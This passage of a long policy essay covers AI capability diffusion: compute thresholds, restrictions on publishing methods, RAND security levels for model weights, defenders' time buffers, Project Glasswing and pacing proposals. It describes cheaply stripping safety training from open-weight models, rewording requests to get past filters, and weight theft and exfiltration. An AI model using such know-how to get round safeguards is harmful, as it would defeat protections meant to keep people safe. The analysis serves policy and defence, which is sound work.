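| 3 | 8 months | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 5 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |

Race results and distillation both shorten these times. If all the speedrun's inventions transferred in full, they would give a one-off gain of 1.6, which at a rate of 3 brings the date forward by about five months. Distillation that gives a follower a sixfold saving cuts the 2.1 years in the middle column to less than six months.

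A legislature could lower the compute threshold each year to keep up with cheaper training. If it started at 10^26 operations and divided by three annually, the threshold would be about 1.2 × 10^24 after four years. Alibaba used roughly three times that much compute to pre-train Qwen2.5-32B, which anyone could download in 2024. The law would then have to cover many harmless models in order to cover a few dangerous ones.

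As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford training runs that exceed a fixed compute threshold, even as better algorithms let dangerous models fall below it. GPT-4's $40 million training run would exceed the EU's threshold. If chip performance per dollar doubles every two years, a run of the same size would cost about $10 million four years later.

Both problems came up in the dispute over Anthropic's proposed federal rules. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP could miss capable models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026). Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25. McCandlish thinks the lower threshold may affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

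David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that 10^25 operations is about a hundredth of what leading models use and that the threshold would impose costs on smaller developers, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports. In an October post quoted by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he had warned that the proposal would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". "Eventually" is reasonable, since chip prices are falling. But his comparison assumes that leading models use around 10^27 operations, and Anthropic's disclosure shows that some use less than a tenth of that.

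The disclosure is also a problem for Toner's argument that a rule can track the frontier by following the largest training runs, since the largest run may not produce the best model. xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet Transformer notes that evaluators didn't find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. This is compatible with the 95% correlation cited by Hendrycks and colleagues, which covers models whose compute differs by many orders of magnitude. Compute differs far less among leading models, so the quality of the methods can determine how they rank.

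Compute remains useful as a first filter because developers can count it before training is finished. A law can then add other criteria, such as test results or a developer's total research spending. McCandlish recommends considering models' capabilities and how quickly AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a single training run.

### Limits on releasing models

A rule can also restrict models by what they can do, whatever they cost to train. Hendrycks and colleagues want an international ban on publishing the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist. This threshold doesn't need adjusting as algorithms improve, but someone has to test each model, and more developers can build one as costs fall. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a general licensing system because good practice changes too quickly and most agencies lack the expertise. They would instead make developers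 partly liable if someone used their models to cause serious harm. Liability gives a large company a strong incentive to prevent such harm, but does little to deter an anonymous group or a developer beyond the reach of the courts.

*Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) argues that restricting a capability is most justified when misuse would be very harmful, other defences aren't enough, and the restriction can leave most legitimate users alone. The last condition becomes harder to meet as training gets cheaper. A government can negotiate safeguards with each company if only three have a capability, but if three hundred have it, the government needs broad rules that also affect many people with harmless uses. A country that bans publication at home also gains little if developers abroad release equivalent weights.

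Even the standard for blocking a dangerous model is disputed. A confidential draft of Anthropic's federal proposal, leaked in October 2026, would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Safety advocates complained that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and the company promised to revise the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). A standard based on harm doesn't go out of date the way a compute threshold does, but regulators would have to predict the harm, and they couldn't recall an open-weight model if they guessed wrong.

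### Restricting the publication of efficient methods

A government might try to stop people from publishing better training methods, since these undermine most of these controls. Closing the speedrun alone would achieve little, because its inventions have probably saved followers a few months at most.

A ban on all publications about training efficiency could do more. Suppose it cut the yearly efficiency gain available to followers from threefold to twofold, while chips kept improving at the same rate. A hundredfold fall in training cost would then take 4.4 years instead of 3.2, a delay of about 15 months. But the ban would need China's cooperation, because DeepSeek published GRPO and Moonshot published the fixes that made Muon work at scale. If the United States alone banned publication, American academics would lose access to each other's work while Chinese labs kept publishing papers like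 these.

Reviewers would also struggle to decide which methods to suppress. In October 2024, nobody could have known that Muon would help train a trillion-parameter model. A cautious reviewer would have to hold back hundreds of similar ideas, most of which turn out to be of little use to large developers.

Restricting public training-efficiency races would make some scientific research harder. A student who can train a GPT-2-class model for $73 can train dozens of variants and study how a change in the data or the optimizer affects each one. Safety researchers need such experiments too, especially if they work outside the large companies and can't see how commercial models are trained.

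Secrecy about methods already limits outside checks on safety. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions may well have protected valuable methods, but they also left readers unable to judge much of the reasoning. Secrecy also affected the debate about thresholds, since public estimates of Claude's training compute had usually been too high.

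Governments could instead allow publication and monitor the large computing clusters needed to use the methods. backslashN (2026) writes in *backslashN's Shortform* that a proposed international agreement called Plan A relied on this idea, and worries that Anthropic's figures undermine it because clusters too small to be monitored may soon be able to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov, another forum user, replies that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, and that the most capable ones may have used more than 10^26 operations. A cluster that can do 10^26 operations in 100 days is hard to hide, but as methods improve, inspectors would have to find much smaller clusters within a few years.

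Cryptography is the closest precedent for restricting a method that anyone can copy. British government mathematicians discovered public-key encryption in secret in the early 1970s, and American academics independently discovered and published it within a few years. The US government later imposed export controls on encryption software, asked for built-in access to private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released his code. Protesters printed encryption code on T-shirts. Kapoor and Narayanan recount that court rulings and government decisions eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption then became the basis of online banking and shopping.

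The encryption precedent suggests that useful software is hard to contain, but it doesn't settle whether governments should try. Encryption mostly protects people, while an efficient training method makes both helpful and dangerous models cheaper to train. Biology offers a different precedent, since researchers don't openly share protocols for making biological weapons. Those protocols have few legitimate uses, so keeping them secret does relatively little harm to science. By the same reasoning, withholding a recipe for training a model to design pathogens would be easier to justify than withholding a better optimizer.

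## Protecting model weights and training methods

A developer can keep its weights and training methods secret, whatever governments decide about publication. Both secrets lose value as competitors catch up, but methods are much harder to guard.

### What a thief gains

Someone who copies a model's weights gets its capabilities without paying for training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the research institute RAND (2024), cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a stolen model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, the cost of training GPT-4 would cover more than 15 trillion tokens, about as much text as Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.

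Someone who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it and has to know its architecture, though an expert may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The weights can also reveal some of the methods used to train the model. But they don't provide the data, staff or computing power needed to build the next one.

RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models belonged to Meta and Mistral, and both companies had already given copies to outsiders. The leaks are therefore little evidence of how well a company can guard a model that never leaves its own servers.

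### RAND's five security levels

After interviewing more than 30 experts, RAND sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and defined a security level to stop each one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), uses the same classes.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
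| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The top cyber powers on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND puts insiders in the third class because they start with access, even though they have far less money than a syndicate. The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations of the fourth class a year. RAND is more cautious about level 5 than about the other levels. It says a system at level 4 can "likely" stop most attacks of its class, while one at level 5 "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

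At level 2, a company keeps its weights only on servers, never on laptops. Level 3 cuts the number of people with access and makes them work through software that limits copying. Level 4 adds hardware that caps how fast data can leave the system. Ergo's weights take up 2.2 terabytes at 16 bits, so copying them out at one megabyte a second would take about 25 days, which leaves time to notice. Some of the experts thought such caps extremely useful, while others thought they would fail and get in the way of legitimate work. At level 5, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection, except when the model is serving users.

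In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach security level 5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community. Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND study, has since proposed a national programme to reach that level (*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). A 2026 draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, begins to set out what the level would require of data centres.

The classes assume that skill takes people and money, and AI is weakening that assumption. *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* (Riley, September 2026) reports the company's warning that one person can now do what used to take a government team. If that's right, a defence built to stop ten professionals may not stop them when they have a good model. Open-weight models with strong hacking skills therefore make theft easier, though they also reduce the incentive to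 steal.

### Where the leading laboratories stand

The best recent evidence is a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Two people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3, which is roughly enough to keep out criminals but not a capable state. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said that neither was fully at level 3.

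Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems, and an outside reviewer could miss defences that a company doesn't disclose. But Anthropic's own account of its defences against states is much the same as RAND's. In an August risk report, the company said that its safeguards weren't meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or state attackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws. It said that the other leading developers don't meet that standard either.

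Anthropic used to commit to pausing if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Since February 2026, the company has argued that some commitments, including one tied to RAND's levels, make sense only if competitors match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the new policy keeps the company's existing ASL-3 protections and names RAND's level 4 in its recommendations for the whole industry.

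Both companies are trying to improve. Anthropic's safety roadmap lists preventing model theft among the areas that need to get better "quickly and dramatically". *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that the two companies were recruiting former intelligence staff. For now, though, it seems safest to assume that a sufficiently determined state could steal a particular model.

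### How many months secure weights buy

A theft brings forward the date on which someone has a capability. If that person would have had it soon anyway, the theft gains little and preventing it protects little:

delay from secure weights = date the actor would have had the capability anyway − date of the theft

Suppose a closed model comes out today and an open-weight model matches it L months later. Someone who can't train a model has to wait for that release. Securing the closed model's weights then delays their access by up to L months, but only if a thief would have published the weights or passed them on. A well-funded rival matches the closed model slightly sooner, because it has its own model before it publishes. The table assumes this happens one month sooner and uses lags of four and seven months, the two ends of AISI's range for hacking skills.

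| Date of the theft | Rival, L = 4 | Rival, L = 7 | Actor waiting for open weights, L = 4 | Actor waiting for open weights, L = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months before release | 6 months | 9 months | 7 months | 10 months |
| Release day | 3 months | 6 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| Two months after release | 1 month | 4 months | 2 months | 5 months |

These are upper limits, since a thief also needs time to get the model running.

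The date of the theft matters about as much as the lag. If a developer waits three months after training to release a model, someone who steals it as soon as training ends can gain three more months. The estimated wait for Anthropic's Mythos was longer than that. Security therefore matters most before the public has heard of a model.

The table covers a single theft, but a spy who keeps access can steal every new model. With a lag of seven months, a rival that relies on its own training stays about six months behind. If it steals each model a month after release, the gap shrinks to about one month until it is caught. The rival can also use the computing power it saves for its own research, or use the stolen model as a teacher, with full access to the probabilities that an API hides.

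L may not be a fixed limit, because researchers measured the lag while followers were already copying from the leaders, through distillation and perhaps through undiscovered thefts. If better security stopped some of that copying, L would grow, and the table would understate the benefit of security. Securing the weights alone wouldn't stop distillation, which American agencies treat as an attack in its own right, according to Townsend (2026), *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*.

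L also depends on which skill is being compared. Open-weight models took eight to ten months to catch up on private benchmarks, so a thief who wanted the model for ordinary work might gain more than seven months. If the developer never releases a model widely, catching up could take longer because followers can't query it.

### Training methods as a second secret

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied how to protect algorithmic insights, their term for the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. They drew on a workshop and interviews with 20 experts.

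A stolen method is less valuable than stolen weights at first, but may be more valuable later. Anyone with the chips to run stolen weights can use them immediately. A method is useful only to a group with the data, engineers and computing power to apply it, but that group can use it in every model it trains from then on. The study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Anyone who stole that idea before it was published would not have gained a model, but could have made each of their later models far more useful.

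Methods are also much smaller than weights, which fill terabytes. The central rule of Muon fits on one line with three constants. An engineer can take an idea like that out of the building without meaning to, and will still know it after moving to a competitor. Using a method requires many people to know it, and it appears in code, documents, slides and conversation. The experts worried most about people, including staff who say too much at a conference or a party. Even the attention mechanism behind the Transformer, one of the most important ideas in the field, is simple enough to leak in an overheard phone call.

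In addition to its levels of protection for weights, the study sets out five for training methods. At level 2, teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it. By level 4, the company restricts foreign travel and remote work and reviews what employees post online. At level 5, staff may have to live on site, and nobody may work on more than one of the most sensitive projects. That limit would be hard on AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from several projects. The experts mostly agreed that such measures were burdensome but necessary for strong security, though they disagreed about whether training methods warranted them.

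A company can aim for different levels of protection for its weights and its training methods. The study gives a hypothetical example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 and its methods at level 2, which would be reasonable if it expected others to discover the methods soon.

### How long a method stays secret

A private method that halves the compute needed for a given result is worth about six months of falling costs, at the middle rate used earlier:

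ln 2 / ln 4.24 ≈ 0.48 years

A secret training method stops giving an advantage once outsiders find an equivalent. If outsiders would take a year to find one, a thief who steals the method three months after its invention gets a nine-month advantage, but if they would take four months, the thief gets only one month.

OpenAI's announcement of o1 revealed its general approach to reasoning, even though it didn't explain how to reproduce the model. Outsiders can see much less of a change to the optimizer, so they have to discover it independently.

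The leading American companies have become far more secretive since 2019. That year, OpenAI described how it had built GPT-2 and published the model's weights, including those of the largest version, which it had held back for nine months over fears of misuse. It disclosed almost none of these details for GPT-4, and in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed information about loss and compute but not about their methods.

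Chinese laboratories and participants in the public races have kept publishing good work. The closed companies can use all of it and give little back, so secrecy protects whatever they know beyond the public methods, but it can't stop those methods from improving. Once a race participant or a Chinese laboratory publishes something a closed company already had, any further money the company spends on guarding it is wasted.

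However, followers gain more from a whole recipe than from any one trick. An outsider who rediscovers one of twenty methods still lacks the other nineteen and doesn't know how they fit together. A departing engineer may know most of them. Public races therefore expose a company's secrets more slowly than staff turnover does, although a company can't use employment contracts to stop outsiders from rediscovering its methods.

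### Whether the protection is worth its cost

Fast diffusion weakens the case for security that slows research. Suppose, for illustration, that level 4 would slow a company's research by 10%, or 1.2 months of progress a year, and would cut the yearly chance of a theft from 40% to 20%. If a rival would steal the model on release day, the table gives an expected saving of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 months at a lag of four months, half the progress lost to security. At a lag of seven months, the saving is 1.2 months, equal to the loss. It would exceed the loss at that lag only if the theft would have happened before release.

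The risk of theft also depends on how many companies have an equivalent model. Suppose each has a 5% chance of losing its weights in a given year, independently of the others. If only one company has such a model, the chance of a theft is 5%, and perfect security there would eliminate it. If ten do, the chance that at least one loses its weights is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, and perfect security at a single company would only lower it to about 37%. This gives some support to Anthropic's argument that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them, though not necessarily to its decision to drop them.

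But the first of these calculations counts only the company's lead over its rivals. If the worry is misuse, the months themselves matter, and losing one out of four is worse than losing one out of twenty-four. Pilz and colleagues use the term "critical period" for the time between a leading developer's discovery of a harmful capability and its spread to malicious or careless actors, because governments and companies can use that time to prepare. For Mythos Preview, this period lasted about four months. A thief who had published the weights in the first week would have eliminated almost all of it. Slower research is also less of a loss when the worry is misuse, since the public doesn't much care which company is ahead.

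The case for strong security therefore weakens as others get close to matching a model. A company could keep its newest model under the strictest protection and relax it once an open-weight equivalent is out. But the highest security levels require isolated buildings and vetted staff, which take years to arrange, and the company has to pay for them before it knows whether an equivalent will follow its model in three months or nine.

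## How much time developers and defenders have to prepare

Hospitals, software companies and health agencies, like a laboratory's security staff, have to start preparing before they know how long they have. Toner's "adaptation buffer" is the time between the best models gaining a dangerous capability and almost anyone being able to get it. During that time, people already know what attackers will soon be able to do.

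The buffer can begin before any model has the capability, if people can foresee that capability clearly enough. Toner thinks this had already happened with biology in 2025, when OpenAI wrote that its Deep Research was close to being able to help novices make known biological threats.

### From forecast to home computer

Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills have already gone through most of the stages. The February date below is based on an outside estimate of when training ended, and the 2027 date is a projection.

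| Stage | Mythos Preview's hacking skills | What can still limit misuse |
|---|---|---|
| People foresee the capability | Some time before release | Planning and early spending on defence |
| A model has it inside the laboratory | Mid-February 2026 | Security of the weights, the choice not to release |
| Selected users get access | 7 April 2026 | Vetting, contracts, logs |
| The public gets a restricted version | June 2026 (Claude Fable 5) | Filters, identity checks, bans |
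| An open-weight model comes close | 14 August 2026 (GLM-5.3) | Hosting firms' rules, defences outside the model |
| It runs on a home computer | About April 2027 | Defences outside the model |

Defenders who got Mythos Preview at its launch had 129 days before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Anthropic's own staff had about six months.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives a framework for sorting the measures in the last column. It traces the path from an AI system to serious damage in five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it in a risky way, that use does initial harm, and wider damage follows. Filters, restricted access and decisions not to build a model act on development or spread. The paper calls measures that act on later steps adaptation, and divides them into avoidance, defence and remedy.

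In their example, a criminal uses a model to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving up passwords. The company can keep its staff's contact details private, which makes the attempt harder (avoidance). It can train staff to recognise such emails (defence). It can also plant false documents on its servers, so that what the criminal steals and sells does less damage (remedy). These measures don't depend on who has the model or whether it has safeguards, so they still work after someone publishes the weights.

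### Safeguards on closed and open models

While a developer runs a model on its own servers, it can give different people different versions. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) describes a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 tasks from a hacking benchmark. The safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt for ordinary customers, and blocked 46 for security teams that Anthropic had approved for defensive work. They blocked none for teams also approved to attack systems with the owner's permission, and the model completed 34 tasks at that level of access, as many as it did without safeguards.

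These are Anthropic's own figures for a fixed set of tasks. An attacker who keeps rewording a request may get further, at least until Anthropic changes the filter or closes the account.

Once the weights are public, the only safeguards left are those the developer trained into the model, and these are often easy to remove. Bernardi and colleagues cite two 2023 studies in which small teams removed them cheaply. In one, Pranav Gade and colleagues undid the safety training of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200. Developers usually teach refusal late in training, when the model already has the dangerous knowledge, so a little more training can undo the refusal.

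A more durable approach is to keep the knowledge out of the model. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the pre-training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text did not restore the knowledge. That is far better than refusal training, but the attack was small. At six operations per parameter per token, it takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOPs, or roughly $25 of chip time at the prices used earlier. A serious group could spend a thousand times as much, though it would also have to find enough suitable text. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

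Filtering looks much less promising for hacking. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) point out in *The Next Mythos Moments* that strong hacking skills emerge when developers train a model to be a good software engineer. A developer can leave out virology and still sell a useful model, but few customers would want one that can't program. Leicht and Phillips-Robins therefore want government testers to build evaluations for open-weight models that assume the safeguards will fail. An open-weight model would then have to meet a much stricter standard than a closed one with the same skills.

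### What Project Glasswing found and fixed

Anthropic (2026) announced Mythos Preview on 7 April together with Project Glasswing, which gave organisations that maintain important software access to the model before attackers could get anything similar. Anthropic named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and about 50 organisations had access in the first weeks. On 2 June, it added about 150 more from over 15 countries and from sectors such as power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

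The partners found flaws quickly. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The Hacker News reports a total of at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July. Anthropic expects the true number to be several times higher, because only some partners answered its survey.

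Fixing them took longer, especially in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and by late May the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which it rated serious. People, mostly at outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the serious ones and confirmed 1,587 as real. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers, who had patched 75. Someone has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, look for an existing fix and write a report before the maintainer writes a patch. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

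Companies that fix their own code can skip most of these steps. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview, to patch over 2,100 flaws.

The backlog of unfixed findings in open-source software was still growing when rivals caught up. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) tracks Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger listed 26,153 findings and 202 fixes on 8 September, less than four weeks after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, and 37,966 findings and 217 fixes by 2 November. Over those eight weeks, Anthropic added about 215 findings a day and recorded a new fix every three or four days.

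The real record of fixes is probably better than the ledger's count of 217. VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic's work, about twice as many as the ledger lists as fixed. The ledger also marks more than 1,600 findings as duplicates of flaws others had found, and some of those may already have patches. Many findings also aren't real problems. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports and rated six others as low severity. The ledger also leaves out the partners' own code, where most of the verified flaws were.

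Nobody outside Project Glasswing can say how much safer the partners' software had become by August, because Anthropic has kept some information secret. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in June, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Some of the secrecy is justified, because publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers.

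VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, doubts that the danger was ever as great as Anthropic suggested. Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws it traced. That is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it is weak evidence about the unpublished flaws, which attackers may not know about yet. The count also excludes attacks that used an AI model to exploit a flaw Anthropic had never found.

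### Patches, vaccines and screening

A patch protects people only after they install it, so a flaw has to come to light well before the buffer ends:

latest useful report = end of buffer − time to write the patch − time to install it

In Anthropic's experience, a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. The software industry then usually gives users about 45 days to update before publishing the details. For a fix to be in place by 14 August, the flaw therefore had to be reported 59 days earlier, by 16 June. The organisations that joined Glasswing on 2 June had at most two weeks to find and report flaws in time. If a patch took 90 days to write, plus the 45 days for updates, the flaw had to be reported six days before Glasswing began.

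Many users take much longer than 45 days, especially the operators of power and water systems. They can prepare more usefully in other ways, such as disconnecting equipment from the internet, requiring a second proof of identity at login, and keeping spare systems ready. Toner also suggests a large programme to teach these operators about AI-driven attacks, and national plans for recovering from one.

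Nobody knew how long the buffer would last. On 2 June Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3, a near match, came ten weeks later. The forecast may not have been wrong, since it was about many companies, but defenders have to be ready for the first open-weight model this capable. Toner warns that the buffer could end without a new model if someone found a technique that made existing public models much better at hacking.

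Biological defences take much longer to prepare than software patches. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a few weeks' head start may have been enough for defenders of important software, but that no government could build up resilience to biological weapons once a model that helps make them exists. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators authorised the first fully tested vaccines eleven months later, in December. That was far faster than for any earlier vaccine, but still nearly three times as long as Mythos Preview's buffer. Making and distributing enough doses took longer still.

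DNA-synthesis screening is technically simpler. Companies that make DNA to order compare each order with known pathogen sequences and check who the customer is. But political progress has been slow. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, moved to make screening a condition of federal research funding only in 2024, and ordered a rewrite of those rules in 2025. Also, if one supplier refuses a customer, the customer can go to another that doesn't screen.

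Governments can hand out protective equipment quickly if they already have it in store, but during an outbreak everyone orders it at once. Masks, unlike most vaccines, also work against pathogens that nobody has seen before. Toner favours measures like these, along with broad vaccines and antivirals, because they don't require anyone to guess which pathogen an attacker will use.

If such defences take years, work on them has to start when people first foresee the capability, before a frontier model has it. Better forecasts are therefore one of the two ways Toner gives to lengthen the buffer. She praises AI companies for running trials that measure how much their models help people with the steps of making a biological weapon. Results showing a small but growing effect could give health agencies a year or more of extra notice without anyone having to stop research.

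### Using the best models for defence

Some people think the buffer matters less than this suggests, because defenders will always have better models than attackers who rely on open weights. For example, a future GPT-7 could protect a network against anyone using GPT-6. Toner accepts that this will work to some extent in some cases, but sees it as one way to use the buffer, not a replacement for it.

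Preparing in advance works best when a defender can find and remove nearly every weakness that an attacker might use. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable flaws and a defender with a strong model fixes 95 of them. An attacker with a weaker model has a 30% chance of finding each of the remaining five, so the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83%. If the defender fixes 99, that chance falls to 30%.

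That calculation is probably too pessimistic about finding flaws, because a weaker model will mostly find easy ones that the stronger model has already found. But the defender still has to fix every flaw. Glasswing's partners had the best model available, and flaws in open-source software were still found much faster than people could patch them. A patch can even leave users more exposed until they install it, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to see what was wrong.

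Models can take over more of this work. Many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to write patches and to check new code before release, and Anthropic expects that developers will eventually catch most flaws before anyone runs the software. In the long run this may well favour defenders. The dangerous period is the transition, when old software is still in use everywhere and its flaws have suddenly become easy to find.

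Many defenders also don't have the best model. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need the most advanced tools, but Glasswing included only about 200 organisations in June. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a partial solution. From 21 August, a week after GLM-5.3, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code and return a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but they couldn't give the model instructions directly. This restriction makes misuse harder while keeping most of the benefit for defence.

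In biology, the advantage of a better model is even smaller. It might design a vaccine in a day, but people would still have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and give it to millions while the disease was spreading.

### Whether a leader can buy time by waiting

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In a sequel on 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend), and no incident had prompted the decision.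 Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

By contrast, in a model by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports this figure in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it is slightly too low.

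The estimate is so small largely because Anthropic's staff can continue their other research during the delay, with help from their existing models. Suppose, for illustration, that the next model would make research 6% faster than the current one does. Going without it for 42 days would then set research back by about two and a half days. The postponed run also benefits from whatever the researchers learn in the meantime. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a run that starts six weeks later gets about 14% more out of the same compute.

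Lifland expects more from a waiting period between finishing a new model and using it for AI research. The wait applies to every new model, so it repeatedly slows the use of each model to build the next. Anthropic is trying a 14-day period. If it kept to this throughout a period of rapid, AI-driven progress, the group's forecasting model predicts a median delay of about two weeks before AI can do all AI research and about four weeks before it can do nearly all office work. Amodei proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide distributions, and they depend on how much AI speeds up research, which is hard to measure.

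Amodei and Lifland are measuring different things. Six weeks is a large part of a lead over competitors that may be only a few months long, and it gives Anthropic's security staff more time to prepare. But it barely delays the date when someone builds a dangerous model.

For defenders outside the company, the effect of a delay depends on how much followers rely on copying. Suppose Anthropic would gain a new capability in January and an open-weight developer would match it in May, but Anthropic waits six weeks. If the follower relies entirely on its own work, it still matches the capability in May, and defenders have the new model for two and a half months instead of four. If the follower can only copy Anthropic, the match moves to mid-June. Defenders still have the model for four months, and they get six extra weeks to prepare before they receive it. The actual effect is probably somewhere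 between these cases, since Chinese developers seem to depend only partly on American models.

A developer can avoid the worse of these outcomes by finishing a model and giving defenders access first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Defenders can then start work while the public, including anyone who wants to distil the model, has to wait. The developer gives up some revenue, and another company may release a similar model in the meantime, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5 less than three weeks after Glasswing began.

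Governments can also impose a delay, but it can easily take time away from defenders. Leicht and Phillips-Robins write that the Trump administration banned access to Mythos worldwide in June, then lifted the restrictions at the end of the month. Such a ban stops defenders from searching for flaws with the model while developers in other countries continue their work. Officials had reportedly delayed a wider rollout earlier because there weren't enough chips to run the model.

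If a company waits for longer than its lead, someone else will take over the frontier. Lifland thinks making the risks from the most advanced AI very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, and would probably require an international agreement. Preparing vaccines and stockpiles and replacing old infrastructure software can also take years, but governments can start on those without anyone else's consent.
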